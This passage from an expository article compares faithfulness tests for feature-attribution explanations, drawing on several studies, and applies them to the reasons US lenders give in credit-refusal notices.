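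The paper rewrites eight common tests in this form and sorts them into three families. Tests in the first family, such as infidelity, check whether the contributions predict changes in the score. Those in the second, such as comprehensiveness, check whether disturbing the top-ranked features changes the score. Those in the third, such as sufficiency, check whether the top-ranked features alone support the score, or whether disturbing the rest leaves it unchanged. Only the first family uses the values of weak contributions. The third alters weak attributes but doesn't compare the result with the contributions the explanation assigns them.

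The earlier example, with removal effects of 2, 1, 0.05 and −0.05, shows the effect of each choice. The table compares two explanations. One gives both weak attributes the wrong sign, and the other's only error is a first contribution of 2.14 instead of 2. The tester removes one attribute at a time.

| Attributes removed | Judgement | Combination | Both weak signs wrong | First contribution 7% too high |
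|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Squared error | Average | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| All four | Squared error | Worst case | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Weak pair only | Squared error | Average | 0.01 | 0 |
| All four | Correct sign | Average | 50% | 100% |
| Weak pair only | Correct sign | Average | 0% | 100% |

Ordinary infidelity, in the first row, rates the two explanations as equally good. Reporting the worst error instead of the average makes the explanation with the wrong signs look better. Restricting the comparisons to weak attributes, or judging signs instead of sizes, reveals the wrong signs, and doing both makes them obvious.

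If the tester takes the weak attributes from each explanation's ranking, the test differs between explanations, and an explanation that wrongly labels a strong attribute as weak adds that attribute to the weak group. Shanklin and colleagues allow comparisons to depend on reference information fixed independently of the explanation. For a voice system, before anyone sees the explanations, the tester could list the attributes whose possible contributions are all below 0.1.

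### Do the tests give consistent results?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues applied checks from psychological testing to two tests of image explanations: deletion, and the correlation between contributions and single-pixel effects. They used 10,000 test images and one network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. They compared four explanation methods with an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using the network.

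The first check was whether a test ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. Consistency was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for random orderings. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for deletion starting with the most relevant pixels, and the correlation test scored between 0.04 and 0.18. Low consistency may not be a flaw in the test, because the best method may differ from image to image. But it makes a method's average result a poor guide to how well the method explains a particular image.

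Deleting the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking of the methods. The edge detector and a method with similar output did best, while SHAP and another method that gives signed contributions did worse than random orderings. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. Edge-like maps give low relevance to large patches of even colour, and replacing those patches with the average colour removes little information. For methods with signed contributions, the pixels ranked least relevant were the most negative ones, so the test began by deleting evidence against the class instead of weak evidence.

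This result is especially worrying for weak attributes, because deletion in that order is one of the few common tests that start with the lowest-ranked features, and an explanation that didn't use the model at all did well on it. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, filling them with random colours instead of the average also changed the ranking of methods. Tomsett and colleagues present these results as an illustration of what can go wrong, since other networks may behave differently.

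### Can the tests recognise a bad explanation?

A good test should at least rate a real explanation as more faithful than a random one. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) checked six tests for this using pairs of explanations. In each pair, one explanation came from an established method such as LIME or integrated gradients, and the other assigned each word a random importance. They call the share of pairs in which a test rates the real explanation as more faithful the test's *diagnosticity*. They measured it on three collections of text with two kinds of classifier, using 8,000 pairs for each combination.

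| Test | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

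The last test does so badly because removing one word rarely changes a decision. Most pairs therefore tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which combine high diagnosticity with few model runs. They also show that, for one sentence from a film review, sufficiency ranked LIME last of four methods, while the test in the fifth row ranked it first.

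These percentages depend on the assumption that explanations from established methods are more faithful than random ones. This is usually reasonable, but it favours tests that resemble the methods. For example, one method scores each word by removing it and measuring the change in probability, much as comprehensiveness does.

A correct explanation also easily outscores a random one, because the random one usually gets the strong attributes wrong. In the four-attribute example, comprehensiveness for the top two attributes would be higher for the correct explanation than for a random one 83% of the time. But if the bad explanation in each pair differed from the correct one only in the signs of the weak attributes, every pair would tie and the diagnosticity would be 0%.

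*Soft* versions of the two recommended tests account for each word's importance instead of just removing or keeping the top words. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that this raised average diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. These figures are far below those in the earlier study, so a test's diagnosticity depends heavily on experimental details.

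*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to extend diagnosticity to explanations written in words, and *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two tests of such explanations disagreed on 48% of cases in one dataset. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies a test to sets of models that perform about equally well. SHAP's ranking of features correlated at 0.63 with the models' sensitivity to those features on housing data and at 0.29 on wine data, compared with about 0 for random rankings. The paper attributes the lower figure to eleven correlated chemical features. Because nobody knows the true contributions, the result can't show how much of the shortfall comes from the explanation and how much from the test.

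### Tests on models with known explanations

Faithfulness tests can be checked by running them on a model simple enough that the correct explanation is known. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained one decision tree on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar images with textured backgrounds. Each explanation listed the pixels that the tree checked to reach its output, weighted by *impurity*, a measure of how mixed the training examples are at a split. The researchers considered these explanations perfect and ran four tests on 2,000 images from each dataset.

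| Test | Value they expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the tests are not reliable enough for real use. They attribute the worse results on textured images to the altered images being unlike any in the training data. Blacking out a region on a black background produces an image that could have been in the dataset, but doing so on a texture leaves an unnatural hole.

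The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the explanations were perfect only in listing the pixels that the tree checked. Impurity doesn't measure how much each pixel changed the output. A split may separate the training examples well even if both of its branches lead to the same output for a particular image. Changing the pixel it checks then has no effect, so a low correlation would be correct. Impurity is also not in the units of the output, so there is no reason to expect infidelity to be 0. Region perturbation measures the average drop in the output as regions disappear, and its definition doesn't require that drop to be 1 for a correct explanation.

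The study doesn't report results separately for weak features, and its explanations gave almost every pixel a weight of zero. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, do separate features by strength, but they check explanation methods, not faithfulness tests. They generated data by adding up twelve effects, four with a coefficient of 0.1, four with 0.4 and four with 1, and trained 200 neural networks on 2,000 examples each. For each feature, they correlated the contributions each method assigned with the true effects over 1,000 new inputs.

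Contributions matched the true effects better as the effects grew stronger. Methods based on Shapley values tended to do best on weak and medium effects. A simpler method, which multiplies the slope by the input value, gave contributions that ran opposite to the true effects for weak two-valued features. A study that pooled all twelve features could have missed this reversal.

However, a network may not have learned the known effects in the data. With 2,000 examples and random noise with a standard deviation of 1, even a linear regression on standardised features would estimate each coefficient with a standard error of about 0.022. That is 2% of a coefficient of 1 but 22% of a coefficient of 0.1. A faithful explanation may therefore match a weak feature's known effect poorly because the network learned that effect badly. Koenen and Wright recognise this when they predict that good methods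 will detect weak effects less accurately.

An additive score avoids both problems because the model itself computes its terms. A tester could therefore plant errors in the weak terms and record how often each test detects them.

### One target or several

Researchers disagree about why the tests conflict. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define faithfulness as the distance between an explanation and the true one. On that definition, the tests are imperfect measures of one quantity. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the phrase "accurately represents the model's behaviour" leaves open which claim about the model has to be accurate. In their view, the tests check different claims, and which claim matters must depend on how the explanation is used.

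The experiments on images support the first view. The question of why a network recognised a frog is the same whether the tester fills deleted pixels with an average colour or with random colours. If the ranking of methods depends on the filling, the likely cause is measurement error. The edge detector's success also looks like a defect in the test, since the detector's output is the same whatever the network has learned. Attributing every conflict to different purposes would make it too easy to excuse a bad test.

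The example with four features supports the second view. The model's score is known exactly for every input, with no sampling or noise, yet the three tests still disagree. More precise measurement cannot settle which test is right, because removing features one at a time, removing two together and keeping only two measure different things. Even the study of decision trees depended on a choice of what counted as a "true explanation", although every step of the trees was visible.

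Koenen and Wright also found that how well a method works depends on what it is used for. Methods based on the slope alone were poor at measuring each feature's contribution to a particular output, but almost perfect at separating relevant features from irrelevant ones when the effects were linear. A developer who wants to discard useless inputs could therefore reasonably prefer a different method from a court that wants to know which features counted in one case.

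Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested the usefulness of explanations with 1,150 participants. People studied images together with a classifier's answers and, in some groups, explanations. They then predicted its answers for new images without seeing explanations. On a scale where 1 means no better than studying the answers alone, the Grad-CAM method scored 1.34 when the classifier was relying on the background to tell huskies from wolves. When half of the images were ones the classifier had misclassified, Grad-CAM scored 0.90 and no method scored above 1. None of the faithfulness measures predicted when an explanation would help. A good result on a general test is therefore a poor reason to expect an explanation to serve a particular purpose. The measures may still be right about faithfulness, because a faithful explanation can be hard to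 understand.

Each view is right about some of the conflicts, and an exact calculation can often show which view applies. If two tests still disagree when the tester knows all the scores and has fixed what removal means, they are measuring different things. If the disagreement shrinks with more samples or more realistic replacements, at least part of it was error. For an additive score with a stated reference, the terms determine what each contribution should be, and the first view accounts for most of what can go wrong. When attributes interact, checking a weak attribute's contribution requires a rule for dividing the interactions.

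The risk with the second view is that if the purpose determines the test, a developer can look for a purpose that suits whichever test its explanation happens to pass. Shanklin and colleagues want developers to publish and justify the choices behind a test. This protects users better if developers do it before they see the results.

### The last reason in a credit refusal

The adverse action notices in which United States lenders give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit show how far an explanation's purpose can determine how it is tested. The duty to give these reasons comes from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation says that a lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant or use any particular method of selecting reasons.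 In 2025 the regulator withdrew its guidance that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms, but the statute and the official interpretation still apply.

The Wells Fargo procedure for writing these notices uses Shapley values on the log-odds of default as its contributions. Naming the *k* largest is the same as choosing the notice with the highest average contribution. Shanklin and colleagues show that it is also equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a faithfulness test:

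$$\operatorname{Corr}_{D}\Bigl(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\Bigr)$$

*N* is the set of factors listed in the notice. The tester draws a random group of factors, *D*, with probabilities from the Shapley formula, and resets them to their values in the approved reference profile. A notice does well if the score falls most when *D* contains many of the factors in *N*.

Suppose a notice has room for four reasons, and the contributions in an additive model are 1.20 for missed payments, 0.90 for high card balances, 0.30 for recent applications, 0.20 for a short credit history and 0.19 for income. The procedure names the first four and omits income. The average contribution of the named factors is 0.6500, and replacing credit history with income would reduce it to 0.6475. The first notice therefore scores as more faithful on the test, although the two averages are almost equal.

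A small change in the reference profile can reverse that order. If credit history counts for 0.04 per year and income for 0.019 per thousand dollars, and the applicant is five years and ten thousand dollars short of the reference, the contributions are 0.20 and 0.19. If the lender instead chooses a reference only three years and seven thousand dollars away, they become 0.12 and 0.133. Income is now the fourth reason, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

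The law partly guides the choice of reference. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one method suggested in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference near the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

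The law covers interactions in much less detail. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card balances raise the log-odds by 4 only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent applications add 2.5. Each interacting factor gets a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the card balance was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

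Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also miss factors that caused a penalty. If the model applies a penalty when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one doesn't change the score, so neither would appear in the notice.

The law doesn't settle the near tie between credit history and income either. Both affected the score, so naming either is accurate. The rule against omitting a principal reason makes it hard to defend naming the one that contributed 0.20 and leaving out the one that contributed 0.19, but it sets no minimum contribution for a principal reason. The lender could name both, or stop after the second reason, where the contributions fall from 0.90 to 0.30.

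The notice is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds. A lender that can choose the reference after seeing the result could use a near tie to replace an awkward reason with a harmless one, so it should fix the reference and the rule for ties in advance. The notice is also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances, and what would help depends on how far they were from approval. Raising this applicant's income to the original reference level would be enough by itself if they missed the threshold by 0.15, but even a clean payment record would not be enough if they missed it by 1.5.
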